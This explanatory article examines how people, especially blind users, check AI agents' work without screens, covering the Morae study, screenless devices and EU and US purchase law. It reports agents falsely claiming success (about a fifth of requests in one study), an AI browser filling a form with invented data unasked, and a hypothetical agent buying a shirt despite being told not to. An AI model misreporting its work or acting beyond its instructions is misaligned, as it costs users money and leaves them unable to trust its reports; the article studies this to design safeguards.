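A notification on a separate device doesn't help someone who can't see it unless software reads it aloud. Screen readers speak the text on a display or send it to a braille device, and many blind people use them all day, including for work. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent to four blind and low-vision people who used screen readers in jobs such as accounting and software engineering. If people can check important work by ear, they don't need a screen as such, and the popular explanation for why people hesitate to delegate by voice needs changing.

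### Checking a name with a screen reader

For *Siri Talks at You*, Abdolrahmani, Kuber and Branham (2018) interviewed 14 legally blind adults who used voice assistants at home or on a phone. The participants liked being able to use apps and services that were otherwise inaccessible to them, but they had trouble with speaking their requests, with the assistants' responses and with controlling how information was presented. Some problems came from using an assistant and a screen reader at the same time. For example, the screen reader could falsely activate the assistant by reading a wake word aloud from the screen.

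*VERSE* (Vtyurina, Fourney and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 53 legally blind people who used both screen readers and voice assistants. More than half (29) asked a voice assistant for information several times a day. Twenty-seven praised assistants for giving a direct answer with little effort, and 27 complained that the answers contained too little information. One said that an assistant offers one or two choices, and if neither is right, it's hard to find anything else. Echo owners who tried to shop for a camera had a similar problem.

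With a screen reader, by contrast, the text stays in place and the user moves through it. *Read with JAWS*, a lesson from Freedom Scientific, which makes the popular screen reader JAWS, explains how to move through text by character or word. Pressing the key for the current word twice makes JAWS spell it, and in phonetic mode JAWS says a word for each letter. Roane State (2025) lists similar commands for NVDA, another screen reader, along with commands for moving by sentence and paragraph.

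A blind user checking an email to Jon before sending it can go straight to the "To" line and have the name spelled out, which reveals whether the program has chosen John instead. Phonetic spelling distinguishes an *m* from an *n* in the address. Bragg and colleagues note that many people set their devices to speak very fast, so the user can then skim the message quickly and return to the address if they have forgotten it.

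The main advantage here is being able to stop at the one detail that matters, rather than better hearing, because blind people did not reliably outperform sighted people in the dictation study described earlier. None of these studies measured how many wrong recipients people catch this way. Most voice assistants read a message aloud once, and the user can at most ask to hear it again. A speaker without a display could let its user move through a message by voice. Vtyurina and colleagues added some of a screen reader's functions to a voice assistant for web searches, and the 12 blind people who tried the prototype particularly valued having several results to explore.

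A display also doesn't help users who can't inspect what is on it. OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 agent that used a web browser on the company's computers, showed users a live picture of that browser. Sighted people could follow every click, but the picture contained no text that a screen reader could read. In a study by Peng and colleagues, blind and low-vision people found Operator easy to instruct but hard to check. One participant often felt unsure whether the changes they requested had taken effect.

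Even a text answer is of little use if people can't find it again. For *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people. One described hearing a chatbot's answer through the screen reader JAWS and wanting to copy it, but said, "I do not know where that answer is."

All this suggests that people need a record they can inspect at their own pace, and that a screen is just the usual way to provide one. The strongest evidence against this comes from a summary of *Designing Accessible Calendar Tools for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, whose participants valued voice for quick tasks but wanted visual verification for complex ones. People with low vision often have some useful sight, so it makes sense for them to use it. The low-vision expert in *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (2026) realised that Comet, an AI browser,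 was still working because he could make out a coloured animation and knew that AI systems can take some time to finish. Comet gave no sound or other non-visual sign that it was working. It also filled in a form with invented data without asking him.

Inspecting a record by ear takes effort, and working through a screen reader is difficult for software too. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60 everyday computer tasks. The agent completed 78% of them in its normal mode and 42% when it had to use a screen reader.

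### What blind users delegate

The people Dey and colleagues interviewed were willing to delegate roughly the same tasks to AI as sighted users are. They were happy to have it prepare a presentation or draft an email, which is much safer than sending one. For financial or medical information, or directions their safety depended on, they preferred to ask a person. A person can look again when asked and may admit to being unsure, while an AI system can sound just as confident when it is wrong.

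A weakness of this strategy, Dey and colleagues point out, is that people have to know in advance which tasks will turn out to be important. Errors are also hard to catch without another source of knowledge. One interviewee noticed a wrong measurement only because they already knew the subject. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people asking questions about images, participants often checked one AI tool's description against another's. That should work well when the tools make different mistakes, but if a photograph is blurred, both may misread the same label.

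*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of what people do in practice. For three weeks, eight blind people used an agent on their own computers for everyday work in Word, Excel and other programs. They could give it commands, follow its progress and review its actions with a screen reader. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, fully completed 52.5% of their 1,258 commands and partly completed another 34%.

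Several of the failures would have been obvious to anyone looking at the screen. In Excel, the agent created a new sheet, did not recognise that it had finished, and kept creating more. Asked to save a document as a PDF, it chose the right format but never pressed "Save". In another case it wrongly told the user that Word had no setting for custom margins. A sighted person might have found the setting by glancing at the menu, but a blind user who believed the agent would have given up.

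Some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, even though they had a record they could inspect. Privacy was probably one reason and control another. One participant wanted the agent to ask "before clicking something important" and did not want it making decisions by itself. Asking first would let the user prevent a mistaken payment instead of discovering it in the record afterwards.

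Participants also stopped trying tasks that resembled earlier failures. After trouble with advanced formatting in Word, some avoided similar editing in OneNote. The 52.5% figure therefore covers only the tasks people were still willing to try, and the agent might have done worse on the rest.

### Morae and when an agent should pause

The agent that Peng and colleagues lent to their four participants for a week took typed commands and worked in a web browser. The researchers had instructed it not to carry out risky steps, such as paying for an order, entirely on its own. Participants made 576 requests that it should have been able to handle, and annotators compared what it reported with what had happened:

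| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did the task correctly | 189 | 33% |
| It reported success but had failed | 113 | 20% |
| It reported success after leaving details blank or using defaults | 107 | 19% |
| It reported success after choosing one of several suitable options | 75 | 13% |
| It did not complete the task | 92 | 16% |

By the annotators' standard, 295 of the agent's 484 reports of success (61%) were wrong. This standard is strict, since someone who asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water and gets one of three flavours at the same price may be content. If only the plain failures in the second row count, 23% of the reports were false.

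Interviews showed that the four participants had been unaware of the alternatives in 95% of the ambiguous cases, though four people can't have produced many cases. Sighted users might have seen the other flavours on the page, but the study included no sighted users for comparison.

Participants still thought the agent made them more efficient. On a selection of tasks, they succeeded 40% of the time with the agent and 25% with only a screen reader, and took 42 seconds per task instead of 217. If every attempt had the same chance of success, someone who repeated each task until it worked would need about 105 seconds with the agent and 868 without it. People can sensibly rely on an agent they don't trust very much when the alternative is that slow.

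Morae is the agent that the researchers built in response. It decides at every step whether to involve the user:

1. It carries out any actions needed to find the options, such as sorting the drinks by price.
2. The model generates and answers questions about the request, such as whether several products fit it or whether it leaves out the date of a flight.
3. If nothing important is unclear, Morae continues.
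4. If something is unclear and Morae has enough information to describe the choice, it pauses and shows a short form that a screen reader can work through. Otherwise it collects more details first.

Morae also makes a clicking sound when it presses a button and a typing sound when it enters text. It plays one tone when it needs an answer and another to confirm that an action has succeeded. Afterwards, the user can have a second model check the result.

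The researchers tested Morae and Operator on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. On those tasks, Morae succeeded 65.6% of the time and Operator 50.8%. On the others, Operator succeeded more often, 55.5% to 44.8%, partly because Morae sometimes paused unnecessarily. About 40% of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or too early.

Which agent completes more tasks therefore depends on how often requests are ambiguous. Morae completes more if over 42% of requests need a pause. In the field study, 38% of the requests the agent marked as complete were ambiguous, and with that mixture Operator would be about one point ahead. Asking more questions does not automatically make an agent better, as Horvitz concluded about LookOut in 1999.

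Users liked Morae much more than these scores suggest. Ten other blind and low-vision people tried nine tasks with each agent and completed an average of 5.5 with Morae and 3.9 with Operator. Morae took about 50% longer, mostly because people were making choices, but all ten preferred it. They rated their awareness of the results at 6.4 out of 7 with Morae and 4.6 with Operator, though Peng and colleagues did not report how many failures people noticed. Their confidence in using Morae independently averaged 6.6 out of 7, which seems high given that they had completed about 60% of the tasks with it.

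The experiment can't separate the effect of the pauses from that of the sounds or of participants' ability to inspect Morae's work with their own screen readers. Participants also disagreed about how often an agent should stop. One was comfortable letting it continue, but thought others would want more pauses and suggested a setting for this. Newer agents probably complete far more of these tasks, but they still can't determine which flavour of water somebody wants if that person has never mentioned it.

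### The Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1

The Humane AI Pin was meant for people who can see a screen but want to look at one less. Humane, a San Francisco company whose two founders had worked at Apple, began shipping it in April 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month. The wearer attached the Pin to their clothes with a magnet, touched it and spoke, and it answered aloud. Instead of an ordinary screen, it had a laser that projected green text onto the wearer's palm when they held out a hand. They tilted the hand to move through a menu and pinched their fingers to select something.

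The Pin could make calls, send texts, answer questions, translate speech and take photographs. It had no shopping feature at launch, so a text or a call was about the most consequential task most owners could give it.

Reviewers criticized the Pin harshly. David Pierce of The Verge had three or four failed interactions for every successful one, and the YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee titled his video "The Worst Product I've Ever Reviewed... For Now". The Pin was slow to answer and often wrong. It also got hot, its battery drained quickly, and its projected text was hard to read in daylight. In June 2024, Humane told customers to stop using the charging case because its battery might catch fire.

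The Verge reported in August 2024 that Humane had shipped about 10,000 Pins and that customers still had only about 7,000 of them. The internal sales figures it cited, which Humane disputed, also showed more returns than purchases between May and August.

People had many reasons to return a Pin besides its lack of a screen, so these returns don't prove that people won't accept an assistant without one. A $699 device that overheats and usually fails would be unpopular even if its owners could check everything it did. The Pin also had a display of sorts. To isolate the effect of verification, someone would have to compare two equally fast and reliable devices, one with a readable display and one without. Nobody did this with the Pin, and the reported figures don't break the returns down by reason.

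A slow assistant may also lead people to skip checks they would make on a faster device. With the illustrative figures used for telephone systems, reading back an email saves the user an average of 21 seconds, not counting the time the read-back takes. An assistant that takes ten seconds to respond at each turn could use up nearly all of that saving.

In February 2025, HP agreed to buy most of Humane's assets for $116 million, and the Pins stopped connecting to Humane's servers at the end of that month. Owners had to download their photographs and notes before then or lose them. A record that only the manufacturer stores is a poor safeguard because users can lose it if the manufacturer closes.

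The Rabbit R1, another pocket-sized AI device from spring 2024, did have a small touchscreen. It cost $199 without a subscription, and its maker promised it would order food through DoorDash and cars through Uber. Reviewers complained about battery life, wrong answers and failed orders, much as they had with the Pin. A screen lets people see what an agent is about to do, but doesn't ensure that the agent completes the task.

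### OpenAI's planned speaker

OpenAI is now making the most closely watched attempt to sell an assistant without a screen. In 2025 it announced that it was acquiring io, the hardware startup of the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). The details of the product come from press reports, not from OpenAI.

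In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's first device would be a smart speaker with no screen. It would also have a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own, according to Constantin's account of the report (*OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, 2026). Kanchwala writes that the speaker will use ChatGPT to answer questions, control household appliances and learn its owner's habits, and should go on sale in 2027 (*OpenAI's First Hardware Device By Jony Ive To Be A Screenless Speaker*). In August, TechSpot relayed another Bloomberg report that the speaker would be shaped like a doughnut and cost more than $300.

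OpenAI's planned speaker would reportedly answer questions and control appliances, which people already use an Echo to do. The reported uses don't include sending messages or making purchases, and OpenAI has not explained how the speaker would confirm such actions if it offered them. If OpenAI applied ChatGPT's current rule against spoken approval to the speaker, the owner would need a second device nearby to approve an email.

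## Payment and contract rules: what a buyer must be shown or asked

If OpenAI's speaker ever takes orders, OpenAI won't have full control over how it confirms them, because contract and payment laws already require some of the steps before a purchase, whatever the customer would prefer. These laws don't cover an email to Jon, so they aren't the reason ChatGPT often asks for approval before sending one. To see what they require for a purchase, suppose someone tells an assistant to order household goods costing 40 euros in Europe or 40 dollars in the United States.

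### The EU's duty to acknowledge payment

The Consumer Rights Directive (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2022) requires sellers to make consumers aware of the main characteristics of the goods and the total price directly before they place an electronic order. The consumer must then explicitly acknowledge that the order obliges them to pay. If they order by pressing a button "or a similar function", the button or function must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the seller breaks the acknowledgement or labelling rule, the order does not bind the consumer.

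Courts have applied the label rule strictly. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that only the words on the button itself count, as LexisNexis (2022) reports. A clear explanation elsewhere on the page therefore can't make up for a vague label. Munich's regional court added that the customer must be able to see the details and the button together without scrolling (LG München I, *Verpflichtung bei Angeboten im Netz hinreichend auf die zahlungspflichtige Bestellung hinzuweisen*, 2023).

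A speaker can't meet that standard, but the directive does not clearly require a screen. Buyers must acknowledge the obligation to pay in every electronic order, while the labelling rule covers only buttons and similar functions. A spoken "yes" has no label, so the natural reading is that the assistant's question must make the obligation clear. A stricter court might treat the "yes" as a similar function, in which case an order placed entirely by voice could hardly comply.

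When a channel has little space or time, the directive also lets the seller give some of the required information elsewhere, but the seller must still use that channel to state the product's main characteristics, the seller's identity, the total price and the right to withdraw. For a kettle, the assistant might say, "One white 1.7-litre kettle from Amazon, 40 euros including delivery. You can return it within 14 days. If you say yes, you're placing an order and have to pay. Shall I order it?" This takes 11 to 14 seconds at audiobook pace, which is tolerable when buying a kettle but tedious for a bottle of detergent.

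The seller must also confirm the contract in a lasting form, such as an email, by the time of delivery. This helps a customer who ordered the wrong kettle, but not one whose order silently failed, because in that case there is no contract to confirm.

Customers have 14 days to withdraw from most purchases without giving a reason, so they can send back a wrong item that a voice assistant ordered, though they may have to pay for the return. The exceptions include food that spoils quickly, personalised goods, and hotel rooms or hire cars for particular dates. If the assistant books a hotel for the wrong weekend, the customer therefore depends on the hotel's own terms.

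### The Dash button and Alexa in court

Amazon's Dash button was a small Wi-Fi device that people could stick to a washing machine or coffee maker. One press ordered a product the customer had chosen earlier. A German consumer organisation sued, and on 10 January 2019 the Higher Regional Court in Munich upheld a ban.

OLG München found two violations in Amazon's Dash Button (*Unzulässigkeit des Angebots eines "Dash Buttons" für Bestellungen bei Amazon*, 2019). The button had no label about payment, and Amazon did not show customers the product details and total price directly before they pressed it. The court also struck down terms that allowed the price to change between orders and let Amazon substitute a similar item of the same brand. Under these terms, a customer who had chosen coffee at 40 euros could press the button months later and owe 45.

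The lower court had held that neither the details given at set-up nor a notification after the order was enough, as the lawyers Stadler and Königseder explain. Customers could cancel free of charge within 15 minutes, according to svlaw.at, but pressing the button still placed an order. An undo button, however useful, therefore doesn't replace the information the law requires before the order.

Becker (2019) reported in *Verbot von Amazon Dash-Button* that the appeal court had refused leave for a further appeal and that Amazon planned to challenge the refusal. Amazon later stopped selling the buttons.

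In an Austrian case, the consumer association VKI complained that Alexa took orders without giving enough information about the goods, the total price and the right to withdraw, and without making customers expressly confirm that they would have to pay. The Vienna Commercial Court ruled that this was unlawful, according to VKI's *Bestellmodus bei Amazons „Alexa“ und „Dash-Button“ nicht gesetzeskonform* (2021). The ruling became final when Amazon withdrew its appeal. By then, Amazon had improved Alexa's ordering process.

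The objections in Vienna were to missing information and a missing acknowledgement, and Alexa can supply both by voice. The case is good evidence that European law requires a proper question before a purchase, but it does little to show that the law requires a screen.

### Making the payer aware of the amount and the payee

The EU's second Payment Services Directive normally requires banks to verify an online payment with at least two of three things: something the payer knows, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. This is called strong customer authentication. The technical standards also require that the payer be made aware of the amount and the payee, and that the approval work only for that amount and payee. If a dishonest program later changes 40 euros to 400, the approval becomes invalid.

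Banks can skip the check for some payments of up to 30 euros, but the kettle costs 40. They can also skip it for somewhat larger payments they judge to be low-risk, so the order might still go through without any check by the bank. The seller's duties under the Consumer Rights Directive would still apply.

The payer has to be "aware" of the amount but doesn't necessarily have to see it, so a smart speaker could announce "40 euros to Amazon". The European Banking Authority accepted voice recognition as a possible biometric factor in 2019, although cloned voices have since made it riskier. Many banks choose to comply by asking customers to approve payments in a phone app, so a voice order often ends on a screen.

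A new Payment Services Regulation may loosen that link. The European Commission's 2023 proposal keeps the rule about amount and payee, but it would bar banks from making authentication depend on owning a smartphone and require them to offer methods that suit people with disabilities. EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the regulation in November 2025. Under the proposal, the regulation would apply 18 months after it enters into force, so the older rules still govern payments today.

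### Undoing a mistake under US law

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's order button for one-off purchases, but it does have a rule that lets customers undo some mistakes they had no chance to catch. The rule is in Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. It covers errors that a person makes while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", which means any program that acts without a human reviewing each step.

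Suppose a customer wants one $20 kettle but says "two", and Alexa places the $40 order without asking for confirmation. The customer can undo the purchase if they promptly tell Amazon about the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning the kettles, and haven't used them. If Alexa had asked, "Two kettles for $40?" and the customer had said "yes", they would probably have lost this right, because the question gave them a chance to correct the error. Sellers therefore have a legal reason to ask, even if customers find the question annoying.

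The Act doesn't require the question to appear on a screen. But a customer might argue that a hurried read-back is not a real opportunity, since listeners often miss substituted words.

Section 10 has two gaps that matter for voice agents. First, it covers only the customer's own errors, so if Alexa mishears "one" as "two", the customer has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Second, it covers only dealings with someone else's agent. Alexa acts for Amazon when Amazon is the seller, but ChatGPT acts for the customer when it buys from a shop. If ChatGPT picks the wrong kettle, the customer can't easily blame the shop's software for failing to prevent an error the shop never saw.

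### When one's own agent disobeys

Federal payment law separately protects people when somebody uses their account without permission. For credit cards, it limits the customer's loss to $50. For debit cards and bank accounts, the limit after a lost or stolen card is $50 if the customer reports it within two business days, and rises with delay. A $40 order is below both limits, so the customer could bear the full loss, but card companies commonly waive the $50. In practice, the outcome therefore depends mainly on whether the order counts as unauthorised.

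Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a hard case in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate. The shop accepted the order because the agent had valid access that the user had granted, perhaps weeks before.

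The user can argue that permission to search is not permission to pay. But under Regulation E, which implements the law on debit cards and bank transfers, if someone lends a debit card to a relative who then spends more than they agreed, the bank can treat the payments as authorised until the customer tells it to stop accepting the relative's payments. An agent with a stored card seems to be in a similar position to the relative. A bank might also argue that software is a tool rather than a person, so the customer made the payment.

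With credit cards, the test includes whether the buyer appeared to have authority. This also favours the shop, because it saw a working account and could not hear the instruction.

The user could reply that lawmakers wrote these rules for people who choose to break an agreement, and that a customer can judge a relative's character better than a model's error rate. The Consumer Bankers Association concluded after a symposium that the 1978 Electronic Fund Transfer Act has "an uncertain application" to payments by agents. Banks have an interest in the answer because they might have to refund the losses, but others see the gap too. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) published a letter asking the Treasury to examine how existing law divides liability for such mistakes.

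| What happens to the order | In the EU | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's assistant places it without asking | It does not bind the customer | The customer can undo it if the error was their own |
| The assistant asks clearly and the customer says "yes" by mistake | It stands, but the customer can return most goods within 14 days | It stands, and returns depend mainly on the shop |
| A thief places it with the customer's card | The bank refunds all or most of it | The customer loses at most $50 in most cases |
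| The customer's own agent places it against instructions | The customer can return most goods within 14 days | Unclear; returns depend mainly on the shop |

### Google's signed records of what the user allowed

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide better evidence for such disputes. It is an open technical standard that shops, payment companies and agent makers can adopt. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of signed records, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy these items, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them.

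When the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the items and the price.
2. A "trusted surface" presents the order to the user, who approves it, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface creates both signed mandates, which contain a code derived from the shop's record. Any later change to the order would no longer match the code.
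4. The payment companies and the shop check the mandates before they complete the purchase.

The trusted surface must not use a language model, so a misled agent can't write the description that the user approves.

A user who will be absent at the time of purchase signs limits instead of a finished order. For example, they might ask for a certain pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to first repeat back its interpretation of the request, which the user confirms with a fingerprint or similar check. The agent later signs the final order with its own key, and the shop compares the order with the limits. If several products fit, the shop can require the user to come back and choose.

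In Luitel's example, the user signed nothing that allowed a purchase, so a shop that followed AP2 would have to refuse the order. Refusing it would be much better than disputing the shirt purchase afterwards.

AP2's specification describes passing the order to the trusted surface "for display to the user", which suggests a screen rather than a speaker. A speaker could use ordinary software to read the order aloud, but it would also need a secure way to establish who was approving the order.

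Mandates also prove what the user signed, which may differ from what the user said. If a user says "fifteen dollars", the agent writes a limit of fifty, and the user approves it without reading, the evidence would support the shop. An early version of AP2 describes a similar case, in which the agent picks the wrong item and the user approves it, and lists the signed record as the key evidence. Luitel recommends that providers also preserve the original request so investigators can compare it with the signed version.

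AP2 does not decide who pays in a dispute; its early version leaves each payment network to set its own liability rules and describes its list of disputes as a guide. Version 0.2 does not specify how long companies must keep the records or how a customer could obtain them. Work on the standard has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

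*AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June (Warner, 2026), would make large online platforms accept agents that users have authorised, on the same terms as the users themselves. Agents would have to follow the user's instructions and expectations and keep real-time records, and providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission. No contract or consent form could remove these duties, so a company could not avoid them by saying in its terms of service that AI makes mistakes.

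Buying a shirt after an instruction not to buy would seem to break the duty to follow instructions. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't say who would bear the loss, or when an agent's action legally binds its user. The regulator could fine a provider without the customer getting $30 back. The June draft also held providers responsible for "a pattern or practice" of violations by their agents, which one mistaken purchase would not establish.

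The required records would still help users find out what the agent did, but Luitel notes that the bill would not require a chain of evidence linking the provider's records to those of the shop and the payment service.

### Could a signed limit replace approval of each purchase?

A spending limit and an order approval protect against different errors. A signed limit of $40 stops an agent from spending $400, but not from buying the wrong $40 kettle. The user can catch the wrong kettle if they read the order before approving it.

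For routine orders, signing one limit in advance may be better than approving each order on a screen. Suppose an agent restocks a household once a week. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a screen check takes 20 seconds and catches 95% of errors, so a year of approvals takes about 17 minutes, while signing the limit takes one. If each wrong order that slips through takes ten minutes to sort out, the limit saves time overall as long as fewer than about one order in 30 is wrong. The error rate would have to be far lower to justify using a limit for a hotel room that the customer can't cancel.

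Many people may not want this yet. In a survey of more than 4,000 US adults, described in Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*, only about a third were comfortable with an agent moving money between their own accounts to avoid a fee, and 15% were comfortable with one applying for credit. The questions were about agents in general, though, and some people might have answered differently if the agent had a firm limit.

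US law leaves room for signed limits, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognises contracts that programs make without a person reviewing them. The remaining problem is who pays when the agent buys something foolish within the limit.

In the EU, much depends on how specific the limit is. Permission to spend 40 euros a week on household goods resembles the Dash button, where the information given at set-up did not count for later orders. An instruction to buy one particular kettle when it costs 40 euros or less is closer to an ordinary order. According to LexisNexis' *CJEU on Article 8(2) CRD* (2024), the Court of Justice held in 2024 that the duty to acknowledge payment applies even when payment depends on a later condition. A seller could therefore ask for the acknowledgement when the customer signs, but the customer would still know only the maximum price, not the total.

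A seller might answer that the agent represents the customer, so telling the agent the exact price just before the order is enough. The Dash and Alexa rulings don't settle this, because in both cases the device belonged to the seller's side. Until a court settles it, a European shop that wants to be sure of its 40 euros has good reason to ask the customer directly for a final "yes".
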